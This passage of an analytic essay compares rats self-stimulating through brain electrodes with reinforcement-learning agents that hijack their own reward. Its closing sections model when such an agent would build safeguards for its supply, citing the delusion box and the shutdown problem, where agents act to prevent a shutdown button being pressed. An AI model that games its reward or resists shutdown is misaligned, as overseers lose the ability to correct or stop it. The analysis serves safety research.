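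Other experimenters found the same preference with other needs. Rossi and Stutz cite a 1967 study of rats without adrenal glands, which lose salt and have to replace it. These rats chose stimulation over salt even when they were short of it.

Unlike Olds's rats, which couldn't reach their supply of current, the rats that starved themselves could have protected their future reward by eating. Food was on the opposite wall of a box about 30 centimetres long, and spending part of each session there would have kept them fit to press for months. They didn't do this, but a rat may have no idea that starving would end the stimulation.

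The schedule made this failure harmful, because a rat that has water for only half an hour a day must stop pressing the lever within that time or wait until the next day to drink. The rat that stimulated itself for 20 days must have left the lever to drink, so thirst can interrupt the pressing when water is available for long enough.

A bodily need can also make an animal press the lever more. Hunger had this effect at some of the sites Olds tested in rats. He also castrated rats and then gave them testosterone. Across 16 animals, hunger and testosterone tended to have opposite effects on the rate of pressing at the same site. He took this as evidence of separate reward systems for food and sex. At a site in the food system, hunger gives a rat more reason to stay at the lever.

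Shizgal proposes that the brain might make this mistake because the current signals how good a reward is, how often it comes and how long it takes, but not what kind of reward it is. The rat would then learn that the lever delivers something valuable without learning what, so a starving rat may have no way of knowing that the current won't feed it.

### How much is a meal worth?

To say when hunger should win, we need a way to put a number on it. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, supply one by combining the idea of a set point with the reinforcement learner described earlier. They treat the body's state as a list of variables, such as blood sugar and temperature, and define drive as the distance of the whole list from its set points:

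drive = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here h₁ is the present level of the first variable and h₁* is its set point. The numbers n and m control how steeply drive rises, and Keramati and Gutkin choose n > m > 1 so that food is worth more to a hungrier animal. The reward from any outcome is the amount by which it reduces drive:

reward = drive before − drive after

Suppose only energy matters, and n = 4 and m = 2. Drive is then the square of the animal's deficit. The table shows what a meal of 4 units is worth to the same animal at three different times.

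| Deficit before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 36 | +64 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | +8 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 | −8 |

In the last row, the meal carries the animal 3 units past its set point, which is worse than being 1 unit short. Most earlier models multiplied the size of a meal by the animal's hunger, so a bigger meal was always worth more. There is a biological reason to expect a penalty for eating too much. Woods (1991) argues in *The Eating Paradox* that a meal, though necessary, itself disturbs the body's balance, and that animals learn responses that limit its effects and its size.

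Needs also compete in this model, so thirst makes food less attractive. If the animal with an energy deficit of 10 has an equal water deficit, the same meal reduces its total drive from about 141 to 106, so the meal is worth 35 units instead of 64. Keramati and Gutkin cite similar findings in animals, such as hunger suppressing sexual behaviour.

Brain stimulation doesn't fit the basic equation, because it brings no variable closer to its set point and so should be worth nothing. But Keramati and Gutkin add a fixed bonus for foods loaded with fat, sugar or salt, which the animal receives however strong or weak its drive is. With this bonus, their simulated animals ate past the set point. Keramati and Gutkin don't apply the bonus to electrodes, but we can treat a burst of current as the bonus without the food.

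Suppose the current is worth 100 units in the time it takes to eat the meal. With a deficit of x, the meal is worth 8x − 16 units, so a rat that takes the larger reward will leave the lever only when its deficit passes 14.5. If a deficit of 12 would kill it, the rat dies at the lever while its hunger is still rising. On this account, hunger would always outweigh the current eventually, and the rats that starved themselves are those whose current was so rewarding that they died first. That fits the faster pressing of Rossi and Stutz's eight rats, though nobody has measured the deficit at which the meal becomes worth more than the current.

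### Why the result on stability needs discounting

Keramati and Gutkin's main result is that an animal rewarded in this way will keep itself healthy just by seeking reward. The result fails if the animal values future rewards as much as present ones. Write D₀ for the starting drive, D₁ for the drive after one step, and so on. Without discounting, the rewards add up to:

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + (D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − final drive

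Every drive in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel and the total depends only on the animal's starting and final drives. An animal that goes from a deficit of 10 to 6, then 2, then 0 collects 100 units of reward. So does one whose deficit first grows from 10 to 12, then falls to 6 and to 0, because it regains the reward it lost while the deficit grew. An animal that starved to a deficit of 30 before it ate would also collect 100 units, provided that it survived.

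With a discount factor γ below 1, the drives in between no longer cancel. For any path that ends at the set point:

discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The sum in the second pair of brackets is the animal's total discounted drive. Since D₀ is fixed, the path with the most reward is also the path with the least total discounted drive. With γ = 0.9, the animal that eats promptly gets about 96 units and the one that delays gets about 82. With γ = 0.99, the difference falls from about 14 units to 1.4. Discounting makes the animal prefer relief sooner and discomfort later, so it takes the shortest route to the set point. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is one reason animals discount future rewards.

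Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents stayed within bounds even where the proof didn't guarantee it. In one simulation, an agent started 30 units from its set point and could move its internal state up or down one unit at a time. Over a million steps, it never strayed more than 40 units from the set point. Agents that started at the set point also stayed within bounds when γ was set to 1. The agents began by moving at random, which rarely took them far in one direction, and each step outward was immediately punished, making them less likely to repeat it. The proof is about the best possible plan, but an agent that learns in small steps can stay within bounds even when that plan would allow it to wander.

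Another condition on the equivalence matters more for hijacked reward. Keramati and Gutkin note that the equivalence holds only while the animal estimates the effects of food on its body without bias. A lever that delivers a bonus breaks this condition. In the model, the animal can then collect a great deal of reward while its body moves further and further from the set point, which could kill it, even though seeking reward normally keeps an animal alive.

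### Is relieving a need rewarding in itself?

Many psychologists would reject the model's assumption that reward is a fall in drive. Drive-reduction theories dominated the study of motivation for much of the twentieth century, and *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes how they fell from favour. Experiments with electrodes in the brain were part of the reason. If the assumption were right, a rewarding current should stop an animal eating. But when experimenters turned on the current at many sites, rats started to eat, drink or mate, and the same rats would work to turn it on themselves.

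The weak appeal of food delivered straight to the stomach was just as awkward, because such food relieves hunger. In one experiment, rats wouldn't press a lever for infused nutrients alone or for the taste of saccharin, a calorie-free sweetener, alone, but they learned to press when the two came together. The review concludes that hunger works mainly by making food and the signs of food more attractive. For example, rats don't eat more in a place where they have often been hungry, but they eat more in response to a signal that has come with food.

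Keramati and Gutkin argue that the brain can't wait for digestion, so when an animal eats, it uses taste and smell to estimate how much the food will reduce its drive. This estimate supplies the reward. Food that bypasses the mouth produces an estimate of zero, so it isn't rewarding, even though it relieves hunger.

Keramati and Gutkin support this with an experiment from 1969, in which thirsty animals had learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenter then disconnected the green key and introduced a yellow one. For one group, the yellow key delivered water to the mouth, and the animals switched to it and slowed down as their thirst went away. For the other group, it delivered the same amount of water straight to the stomach, and the animals never adopted it. Yet when animals received water by both routes, they stopped after the same total amount, however it was divided. Water seemed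 to be rewarding only when it passed through the mouth, but the animals seemed to stop based on the total amount their bodies received. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animals behaved the same way.

An estimate based on taste can be wrong. Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, applied the model to rats that were short of sodium. These rats avoid potassium salt but drink lithium salt as readily as sodium salt, because lithium and sodium taste alike to them, although lithium does nothing for the deficit. In the simulations, agents given a choice between sodium and lithium chose each about 40 per cent of the time. Duriez and colleagues let the estimate change as an agent experienced what a drink did to its body. Such learning could help explain why some rats came to work a little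 for food delivered through a stomach tube.

The dogs that received their daily calories through a vein still ate as usual and soon became obese, which is harder to explain. In the homeostatic model, fullness depends on the body's actual state, so a dog already at its set point should have found more food unpleasant. A fixed bonus for taste would make the dog stop at a somewhat higher level, but it wouldn't explain why the infusions didn't reduce how much these dogs ate.

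The review also describes an experiment that both theories can explain. Rats learned that a lever appearing through the wall meant a mouthful of disgustingly salty water, and they shrank from the lever. Drugs then made them lose sodium overnight. When the lever next appeared, they jumped on it and licked it before they had tasted the salt again. An incentive theorist would say the need for sodium had made the lever attractive. A homeostatic agent would behave the same way if it remembered which outcome the lever predicts and worked out that outcome's value from the body's present state.

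The dispute mostly affects how strongly we should expect hunger to draw an animal away from hijacked reward. If hunger works mainly through food and the signs of food, it will give an animal in a bare box little reason to leave the reward lever and search for something to eat. But Rossi and Stutz's rats had a food lever in front of them that they had used for days, so a lack of reminders of food can't explain why they starved.

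### Eating less and gathering less are different things

In the homeostatic model, a need that food can satisfy limits how much an animal eats now, but this doesn't imply a limit on how much it will try to obtain. An animal at its set point would lose 16 units of reward by eating another 4-unit meal. Storing the meal somewhere safe doesn't change the animal's energy level, so the only drawback is the effort.

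Suppose an animal foresees that its food will run out in 20 steps, after which its drive will jump from 0 to 100 and stay there. Preventing this is worth about 12 units to the animal now if γ = 0.9, and about 82 if γ = 0.99. If storing food carries a penalty of 20 units, an animal with γ = 0.9 does nothing, while one with γ = 0.99 starts at once, though neither is hungry yet.

Keramati and Gutkin show that an agent driven by set points can learn to act before a deficit appears. They simulated an experiment in which rats received an alcohol injection after a signal each day. The alcohol lowered the rats' body temperature at first, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the rats got the signal without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. The simulated agents learned to do the same because it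 kept them closer to the set point over the following day. Keramati and Gutkin predict that animals can also learn deliberate preparations, such as pressing a lever for heat when a signal warns of cold.

A homeostatic drive can even strengthen the motive to secure a supply. Because drive rises faster than the deficit, one severe shortage can be worse than many mild ones. If drive is the square of the deficit, a constant deficit of 3 gives a drive of 9, while a 10 per cent chance of a deficit of 10, and otherwise none, gives an average drive of 10. The animal would prefer the constant deficit, even though it is three times the average deficit of the risky option. When Keramati and Gutkin let a simulated animal choose between two compartments that provided the same average amount of food, it came to prefer the one with the steadier supply.

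Set points limit how much an animal can use in a day, so it has less reason to gather endlessly than an animal that always wants more. But the limit applies to each day separately, so an animal facing a long winter still has reason to store many days' worth of food. Stored food can also rot, or a rival can steal it, so the animal has reason to keep more than it expects to eat and to guard what it has.

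Hoarding animals behave much like this. A squirrel buries nuts in autumn, when it has plenty to eat, and keeps burying them after it is full. It may do so by instinct, with no idea that winter is coming.

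## Do hijacked animals leave their supply unprotected because they cannot plan?

Squirrels bury nuts by instinct, but a rat has no instinct for protecting an electric current, so it would have to learn how to protect its supply or work out that the supply might fail. It would also have to want future stimulation enough to act beforehand, but that desire may fade too soon after the last burst, or the rat may be unable to act on a need it doesn't yet feel.

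### A motive that fades

Olds's first rat fell asleep when the current stopped and went back to work after one free shock. Psychologists call this priming, where a little free stimulation makes an animal want to work for more. Shizgal describes priming in a runway, a six-foot alley with a stimulation lever at the far end. A rat sits grooming behind a barrier until the experimenter gives it a few bursts of current. It then becomes alert and hops at the barrier as if trying to climb over, and when the barrier drops it sprints to the lever.

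If the experimenter disconnects the lever, the free bursts lose this effect within a few trials. The rat sniffs at the open barrier, lies down and yawns. Priming therefore depends on what the rat expects to find at the other end, and can't be mere agitation.

The psychologist Charles Gallistel measured how the effect changes with time in an experiment he defends in *Comments on Panksepp et al* (Gallistel, 1969). Some rats ran down an alley for stimulation and others for water. When he lengthened the gap between runs from 5 seconds to 60, the thirsty rats ran faster but the rats running for stimulation slowed down. They slowed on the first run after the change, before receiving any reward under the new timing, so they couldn't have learned that the reward was now worse. Gallistel concluded that each burst of stimulation leaves a drive for more, and that much of this drive disappears within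 a minute.

Panksepp and two colleagues repeated the experiment and got the same slowing, but they noticed that about half the rats in the two studies drifted back towards their old speed over the following days. Gallistel attributed the drift to ordinary daily variation, and seven of his eight rats still ran at a significantly different speed on the last day. Panksepp's group replied that chance alone should produce such a drift in about one rat in twenty. They suspected that the rats had overreacted to a change in how good the reward was, then adjusted. If they were right, an experienced rat's motive may survive a one-minute gap better than Gallistel's first trials suggest.

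Priming also affects what a rat chooses. Shizgal describes two experiments in which thirsty rats could have either stimulation or water. They chose stimulation if they had just received some for free, and otherwise chose water. This may help explain why Rossi and Stutz's rats ignored water for a whole session, since each press would have primed the rat for the next one.

*Runway performance of rats for brain-stimulation or food reward* reports a similar conflict with food: priming made rats run faster for stimulation but more slowly for food. Their speed changed at once when the amount of priming or their hunger changed, but gradually when the reward at the end of the alley changed. Priming thus behaves like a temporary drive. Sax and Gallistel (1991) found that good priming needs substantially more stimulation than a reward that keeps a rat working as hard as it can, and they suggest that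 priming is a brief excitement after one or more very large rewards.

Panksepp reports that an animal's urge to press can weaken simply because time passes without access to the lever, and that this happens with milk squirted into the mouth as well as with electrical current. He also cites the psychologist Herberg, who attributed part of the rats' quickness to give up to their training. A rat that has had thousands of bursts of current in an unbroken series gives up sooner when they stop, and sooner still if its current has stopped in earlier sessions. An animal's sudden loss of interest may therefore partly reflect what it has learned about the lever.

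### How long will a rat wait?

Delay makes it hard for a rat to discover what its own actions do. In *Reinforcement delay of one second severely impairs acquisition of brain self-stimulation*, Black, Belluzzi and Stein trained groups of rats with 1, 2, 3 or 6 seconds between the press and the current. Pressing again during the delay restarted it. Even a one-second delay severely impaired learning. A rat that accidentally did something to keep the current on an hour later would have almost no chance of connecting that action with the current.

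Once rats have learned how the levers work, experimenters can test them with longer delays. *Dopaminergic Lesions of the Dorsolateral Striatum in Rats Increase Delay Discounting* describes rats choosing between weak stimulation immediately and stronger stimulation after up to 15 seconds. Damaging the dopamine supply to one part of the striatum made the rats less willing to wait. Even 15 seconds is much shorter than the time it might take to secure a power supply.

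Longer gaps between rewards can also make animals work less. In *Phasic excitation of ventral tegmental dopamine neurons potentiates the initiation*, mice pressed a lever to stimulate their own dopamine cells. A compulsory wait of one second after each reward significantly reduced their pressing, and waits of 3 or 10 seconds reduced it further. But the waits also limited how many rewards a mouse could earn, so the mice may have pressed less because there was less to gain rather than because they were impatient.

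Shizgal also reports that rats settle for less stimulation when each burst takes more presses. But when food takes more work to get and the test box is their only source of it, they work harder and keep their intake nearly constant, even as the required work rises over a wide range. An animal that accepts less stimulation when it has to work harder for it seems unlikely to do much to protect its future supply.

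The other finding is that lengthening a train of pulses makes it more attractive to rats at first, but the effect soon levels off, and they then show no preference for a longer train of the same strength. Shizgal suggests that rats remember something like the peak of the experience and ignore its duration. An agent that adds up its reward without discounting would value 1 unit per step for 20 steps twice as much as 1 unit per step for 10 steps. An animal that remembered only the peak would value them equally and gain nothing from making the reward last. However, these experiments compared single trains of pulses, so they don't show that a rat is indifferent between an hour's access to the lever and a day's.

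### Better procedures keep rats at work

For about a decade, researchers believed that rats would work for brain stimulation only if it came often. In a 1955 experiment, rats made eight presses for each burst, or pressed for bursts that came about every 16 seconds. Pliskoff, Wright and Hawkins (1965), in *Brain Stimulation as a Reinforcer*, got rats to work much longer for stimulation by using two levers. The first was always in the box but gave no current. Pressing it according to the experimenters' rule made the second lever appear, and every press on the second delivered stimulation.

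According to Panksepp's summary, rats would press the permanent lever 200 times to bring out the other lever. They also kept working when only a press made after 30 minutes counted, and when they had to leave the lever alone for three minutes before pressing it. The rats' earlier failures therefore did not reflect a fixed limit on how long they would work without stimulation. The change in procedure may have helped because the rat was working for a run of bursts rather than one.

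A signal can also prompt animals to resume pressing after a long gap. *Successive sensory discriminative behavior maintained by intracranial self-stimulation reinforcement* describes rats that learned to press a lever when a noise and a light came on together, because the lever worked only then. The time between signals varied from 7.5 seconds to 30 minutes, but it did not affect how soon the rats started pressing or how fast they pressed. This is hard to explain if rats can press only while a drive from the last burst of stimulation lasts.

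A rat's interest in stimulation can therefore fade within a minute in an alley and still return at full strength after half an hour when a signal indicates that more is available. That makes short-lived motivation a weaker explanation for the rat's failure to guard its supply. But someone has to provide that signal, and nothing in the usual box warns the rat of a power failure, so nothing would revive its interest in time to prevent one.

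### Acting on a need before feeling it

In 1997 the psychologists Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis set out the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, named after earlier researchers. It holds that non-human animals can't act to meet a need they don't currently feel. On this view, a thirsty animal may search a long time for water, but an animal that has just drunk its fill won't store any for tomorrow. Instinctive preparations don't count against the hypothesis, because an animal can make them without knowing what they are for. Refuting it requires an animal that prepares flexibly for a future need different from its present one, without earlier rewards having trained it in that action.

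Western scrub-jays, crow relatives that hide food and dig it up later, provide the best-known evidence against the hypothesis. Psychologists at the University of Cambridge kept jays in cages with a room at each end. Each jay spent some mornings shut in a room where it always got breakfast and others in a room where it never did. In the evenings the jays ate powdered nuts, which they couldn't hide. One evening the experimenters gave them whole nuts and opened both rooms, and the jays hid about three times as many in the room where they never got breakfast.

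Critics replied that the jays might have learned to associate that room with hunger, which could prompt them to hide food there without planning for the next morning. In another version, both rooms provided breakfast, but one always offered peanuts and the other dog biscuits. The jays tended to hide each food in the room that lacked it. Hunger can't explain this, but the jays might have followed a simple rule of hiding each food where they had seldom found it. In 2021, Piero Amodio and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether Eurasian jays follow this rule or plan ahead. Neither explanation fitted the results, because the birds spread their food roughly evenly.

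Another experiment separated present and future needs more directly. Jays that have eaten a lot of one food temporarily lose interest in it but still want others. The experimenters fed jays one food before letting them hide food, and a different one before letting them recover what they had hidden. On the first trial, the jays hid less of the food they had just eaten. On the next two, they switched to hiding the food they would want later, although they didn't want it at the time.

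This is close to what the hypothesis rules out, but the jays switched only after they had been through the procedure once. The associative explanation is that finding a food it wants reminds a jay of hiding that food, and the pleasure of finding it strengthens the habit of hiding it. If so, the jay prepares for its future appetite without imagining it. Jays also hide stones, which they will never eat, so hiding something doesn't prove that a jay is planning.

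Apes and ravens have passed planning tests that depend less on instinct. In 2006 Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call taught bonobos and orangutans to get grapes out of a device with a tool. They blocked the device, let each ape take something from a selection of tools, and sent the ape to another room for an hour. The apes often took a suitable tool and brought it back, and two also did so after a night away. In 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath taught five ravens to open a box by dropping a stone into it. The ravens usually picked the stone from a tray of objects 15 minutes before they could use it, and still did well when the wait was 17 hours. Ravens don't use tools in the wild, so an instinct for hiding food can't easily explain these results.

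In both experiments, though, the animals probably already wanted the treat when they chose the tool. Apes that carry a tool for an hour show that they can prepare for a later opportunity, but not necessarily for a later need. Critics also pointed out that only the useful tool had led to rewards before, so an animal could pick it because it had become attractive. Johan Lind tested this idea in 2018 with simulated learners that formed associations but couldn't imagine the future. These learners reproduced the main results from both apes and ravens.

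Rats can look a short way ahead. In one experiment, rats collected food from a maze with twelve arms, and experimenters interrupted them for 15 minutes, sometimes early in the task and sometimes later. If rats remember the arms they have visited, they should make the most mistakes after a late interruption, when that list is long, whereas if they remember the arms still to visit, they should make the most after an early one. The rats did worst when the interruption came about halfway, which suggests that they first remembered where they had been and then switched to remembering where they still had to go. Redish, whose model of addiction appeared earlier, and Adam Johnson recorded the activity of brain cells that normally signal a rat's location. When a rat paused at a junction, the cells briefly signalled places along one path ahead and then the other.

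Animals seem to find it harder to anticipate a future need. In 2006 Mariam Naqshbandi and William Roberts offered squirrel monkeys and rats a choice between a small and a large helping of food that would make them thirsty. The researchers withheld water and returned it much sooner if the animal took the small helping. The monkeys gradually switched to the small helping, but the rats kept taking the large one. The rats may have been unable to foresee their thirst, or they may have failed to learn because the consequences of their choice came long after it.

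Even if the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis is true of rats, it doesn't by itself explain why a rat fails to guard its supply while pressing the lever. The rat wants more current now, so guarding the supply would serve a need it already feels. To explain why it does nothing, we would have to add that it can't foresee an interruption, or can't see how its own actions might prevent one. The hypothesis does apply between sessions, when the wish for stimulation has faded and the rat has time to prepare.

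### A rat with nothing to guard

A simpler explanation is that the rat had no opportunity to protect its supply. It had one lever, no warning that the current might stop and no way to prevent that. Even a good planner could have done little more than press the lever, so the standard experiment can't show whether poor planning played any part.

When experimenters have given rats a little more control over their stimulation, the rats have used it. Stein and Ray's rats adjusted the strength of their own current by switching between levers. Pliskoff's rats pressed a lever that produced no stimulation because it gave them access to one that did. This is a modest version of securing a supply, but the rats had learned it through repeated reward, and they were gaining access to the supply rather than defending it.

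Shizgal describes rats that come closer to defending their reward. Stimulation at many sites has unpleasant side effects, but experimenters can keep these small by choosing the site and the pattern of pulses. A rat will then press a lever to start a long train of stimulation and will not press a second lever that would stop it. If the experimenter interrupts the train, the rat rushes to start it again. Shizgal infers that a rat "would strive to prevent interruption" if it could, but he knew of no experiment that had tested this.

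He proposed offering the rat another reward at various moments during a train of stimulation, on condition that the stimulation stopped. The size of the reward needed would be a good measure of how much the rat wanted the current to continue, but it wouldn't show whether the rat could protect stimulation that it expected later.

An experiment could separate opportunity from planning by powering the rat's stimulation with a battery that the rat can recharge by turning a wheel. If the rat doesn't turn the wheel, the stimulation stops for ten minutes. An identical wheel that charges nothing would show how much the rat turns wheels for exercise. The experimenters would vary the time between the rat's access to the wheels and the loss of power, and whether the rat had recently received any stimulation. The table gives the predictions.

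| When the rat has access to the wheels | If it lacked only the opportunity | If it can't look far ahead | If it acts only on needs it feels now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds before the failure, during stimulation | Charges the battery | Charges the battery | Charges the battery |
| Hours before the failure, during stimulation | Charges the battery | Ignores it | Charges the battery |
| Hours before the failure, after a day without stimulation | Charges the battery | Ignores it | Ignores it |

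If the rat were trained through hundreds of power failures, it might learn to turn the wheel from habit, much as rats learn to press a lever that prevents a shock. The experimenters could instead use a battery that runs a heat lamp to teach the rat what the wheel does, then connect the wheel to the stimulation and count only the first trial. They would also have to run the test with a food dispenser, because a rat that protected neither food nor current may have failed to understand the wheel. If it protected its food but not its current, that would be evidence about hijacked reward.

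### People with electrodes

People can plan for needs they don't yet feel, so studying people with electrodes partly controls for the rat's limited ability to plan. The evidence is scarce, and much of it comes from Robert Heath, a psychiatrist who began implanting electrodes in seriously ill patients in the early 1950s. The Next Web reports that some of his patients pressed buttons to stimulate themselves, and described extreme pleasure and an overwhelming compulsion to repeat it. In the early 1970s Heath also used stimulation to try to change the sexual orientation of a gay man known as B-19. By Heath's account, this patient protested strongly when staff disconnected him.

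These experiments were unethical, and they are poor evidence. Heath worked with a few patients whose illnesses could have affected their behaviour and their reports. There is no evidence that he changed B-19's orientation, although he convinced himself that he had. Other scientists failed to reproduce his reported result that blood from people with schizophrenia could induce its symptoms in healthy people, which is another reason to treat his descriptions with caution.

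Heath's own results also complicate the picture of patients enslaved by pleasure. *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963) describes two people and concludes that patients will press at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. One kept pressing because the current made him feel that he was about to recover a memory, which never quite came. An observer who only counted his presses could easily have mistaken his frustration for pleasure. We can learn little from the patients about securing a supply, because Heath's team controlled the equipment, much as Olds controlled the rats'.

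The patient with the brain stimulator, described in *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy and colleagues, 1986), had far more freedom than a rat in a lever box. She was 48 and had an electrode in her right thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. She tampered with the device to try to change her own reward channel, which no rat could have done. This showed initiative, but she was trying to make the stimulation stronger rather than protect her supply.

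She also asked her family to limit her access, which suggests the opposite, though she soon reversed these requests. She evidently foresaw that she would use it too much, and so tried to limit her supply.

The way people and animals discount delayed rewards may explain such reversals. Shizgal reports that the value of stimulation, like that of natural rewards, seems to fall along a curve known as a hyperbola:

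value now = full value ÷ (1 + k × delay)

Here k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1 per hour, stimulation is worth 10 units when it happens, and an evening with the family, which begins three hours later, is worth 30 when it happens. When the stimulator is within reach, stimulation is worth 10 to her and the evening only 30 ÷ 4 = 7.5, so she reaches for the dial. Six hours earlier, stimulation was worth 10 ÷ 7, or about 1.4, and the evening 30 ÷ 10 = 3, so she would have asked somebody to hide the device. An agent with a constant discount factor never changes its mind in this way, because each passing hour raises the value of both options by the same proportion.

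The numbers are invented, and other explanations are possible. She may have asked for help when she felt guilty or unwell and wanted the stimulator again when her pain returned. Her compulsive use was also associated with anxiety attacks, feelings of unreality and drinking too much water, any of which could have contributed to her inactivity. Portenoy and colleagues conclude that the case shows deep brain stimulation can be addictive. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) mentions a similar case from 2005, but even if the condition is real, its first patient may not have been typical.

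Her case counts against the claim that anything able to plan will devote its planning to protecting a hijacked reward. She cared about other things too, at times enough to give the stimulator up. But her relatives took it away because she had asked them to, and she evidently got it back by demanding it, so we don't know how hard she would have fought for it if they had refused to return it.

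## Which of these limits would change what a planning agent does?

The rats at the lever had several of these limits at once. In a small model, we can start with an agent that can plan and protect its supply, then add each limit in turn.

### Collecting or protecting

Suppose an agent has hijacked its reward and gets 1 unit at every step until something ends the supply for good. The chance of that is h = 0.001 per step. The agent can simply keep collecting. Or it can stop for 50 steps, earn nothing, and build a safeguard that cuts the later chance to h′ = 0.0001. The two options are worth:

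staying put = 1 ÷ (1 − γ(1 − h))

protecting = (γ(1 − h))⁵⁰ ÷ (1 − γ(1 − h′))

Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ and also by 1 − h, because the supply may fail first. Over the 50 steps of work, the value is therefore multiplied by [γ(1 − h)]⁵⁰.

| Discount factor γ | Planning horizon (steps) | Staying put | Protecting | Longest job worth doing (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
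| 0.9 | 10 | 9.9 | 0.05 | None |
| 0.99 | 100 | 91 | 57 | 7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 500 | 823 | About 300 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 909 | 4,730 | About 1,550 |

The agent accepts the 50-step safeguard job only when γ is above about 0.9965, a horizon of just under 300 steps. The horizon must be nearly six times as long as the job because the work comes first and the benefit arrives slowly. But an agent with γ = 0.99, which refuses the 50-step job, would accept one of 7 steps, so a short horizon rules out only safeguards that take too many steps.

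Thornley (2024) proves more generally, in *The Shutdown Problem*, that under certain conditions a more patient agent will give up more to influence whether somebody presses its shutdown button.

In the model too, patience matters only if the agent knows about the threat and the safeguard.

### Satiation makes protection cheaper

Now suppose the agent is periodically sated, so that the reward is worth nothing to it for 50 steps, then 1 unit per step for the next 50, and so on. It loses no reward if it builds its safeguard during the first sated stretch. With γ = 0.99, staying put is worth about 33.2 units and protecting about 35.6, so the agent now builds the safeguard, which it refused to do when it was insatiable. Even with γ = 0.9 it gains by protecting, but by less than a thousandth of a unit, so any small penalty for building would deter it.

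Satiation reduces what a very patient agent gains from protection. With γ = 0.9999, protection adds about 1,900 units instead of 3,800, which is still more than enough for the agent to choose it.

This result assumes that the sated agent still values the reward it will want later, which an animal that acts only on present needs would not. It also assumes that satiation wears off. If reward permanently stopped counting after a fixed total, the agent would have much less to protect.

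### An agent that can do both at once

A machine that controls its own reward may be able to do other things without first becoming sated. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau study idealised agents with a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter its observations before it receives them. Each of the agent's actions has two parts: a program for the box and an action in the outside world. A reinforcement learner can use the program to set its reward to 1, the maximum, and still use the outside action for anything else. It will start using the box once it is confident enough that the box exists. If it expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, a confidence of just over two-thirds is enough.

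Hibbard calls the delusion box a precise analogy to the rat's lever, but a rat has to stay at the lever to get its current, while the agent with the box can collect its full reward and work on something else. In the model, the agent therefore loses no reward during the 50 steps it spends on protection. Protection then gives a net gain at every discount factor above zero, although with γ = 0.9 the gain is only about 0.0004 units.

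Ring and Orseau first treat their agents as immortal, so the agents lose nothing by using the box. They then place each agent's code inside the world, where other things can rewrite it. In their example for the reinforcement learner, the code is either the original, which gets a reward of 1 at every step, or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and gets 0. The agent's total reward then equals the number of steps its original code survives, so its best plan is also the best plan for an agent whose only task is to survive.

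The equivalence depends on some generous assumptions. The agent knows how its environment works, and it gives equal weight to every reward within a fixed horizon. If that horizon were 40 steps, a safeguard that took 50 steps to build would be worthless to it, even if building it didn't reduce its reward. Ring and Orseau compare the agent with a human drug user, but note that it doesn't lose its ability to reason or to receive information about the world.

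Two of their other agents do lose that information. One seeks a goal that it recognises from its observations, and the other tries to predict its observations correctly. To get the most from the box, each has to replace its real observations with ones that meet its aim, so it can no longer watch for danger. What such a machine hijacks therefore limits how well it can protect itself. A robot that feeds its camera a false picture may guard itself much less well than one that changes only the number for its reward.

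An agent that wants to survive doesn't need to try to conquer anything. If the environment seems to delete the survival agent's code for a step whenever the agent takes a certain action, the agent will eventually stop taking that action, even if this leaves it ignorant of something useful. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal-seeking agent might make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. Only eliminating threats resembles what the resource-seizing view predicts.

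### Fatigue, tolerance and other needs

Fatigue makes protection take longer because a tired agent, unlike a sated one, can't work during its breaks. An agent that has to rest for one step after every step of work needs 100 steps for the same job, so it chooses to protect only if γ is above about 0.9978, a horizon of roughly 450 steps. Both of the patient agents in the table still choose to protect.

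Work may also be unpleasant. Suppose each step of it subtracts c units in addition to the reward the agent loses by working. With γ = 0.999, the agent gives up on protection once c exceeds about 6.8, so a step of work has to be nearly seven times as bad as a step of reward is good. With γ = 0.9999, c has to exceed about 79. Fatigue can therefore change what an agent near the flip does, but it would have to be extreme to stop a very patient agent from doing a single job of this size.

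The effect of tolerance depends on whether the agent can raise its dose. If it can't, tolerance works much like impatience, because later rewards are weaker and so less worth protecting. Suppose each step of reward makes the next one 2 per cent weaker, and the loss is permanent. Even with γ = 0.9999, staying put is worth about 47.4 units and protecting the supply about 46.9, so the agent leaves it unguarded.

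If the agent can raise its dose, tolerance makes it run out sooner. A stockpile that would last 1,000 steps at a constant dose lasts only about 240 if the dose has to grow by 1 per cent per step. With γ = 0.99, running out after 1,000 steps takes almost nothing from the agent's 100 units of discounted reward, but running out after 240 takes about 9. An agent that would have ignored the later shortage now has a reason to look for more. A machine that can satisfy its tolerance by writing a larger number doesn't have a stockpile to use up.

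Tolerance could make an agent welcome an interruption. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad sets out a theorem of Thornley's about agents with a shutdown button. Under its conditions, an agent that prefers to keep running will try to prevent the button from being pressed, and one that prefers what it expects after the press will try to press it. An agent would have the second preference if it expected every future dose to leave it worse off than nothing and couldn't stop taking them.

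Other needs take up time, so they lengthen the job just as rest does. They may matter more because they also give the agent other rewards to fall back on. Suppose the agent could collect ordinary rewards worth r units per step after losing its hijacked reward, but not while building the safeguard. With γ = 0.999, it stops protecting the hijacked reward once r exceeds about 0.87. With γ = 0.9999, r has to exceed about 0.99. Competing needs can therefore reverse the agent's choice, but only if ordinary rewards are nearly as large as the hijacked reward.

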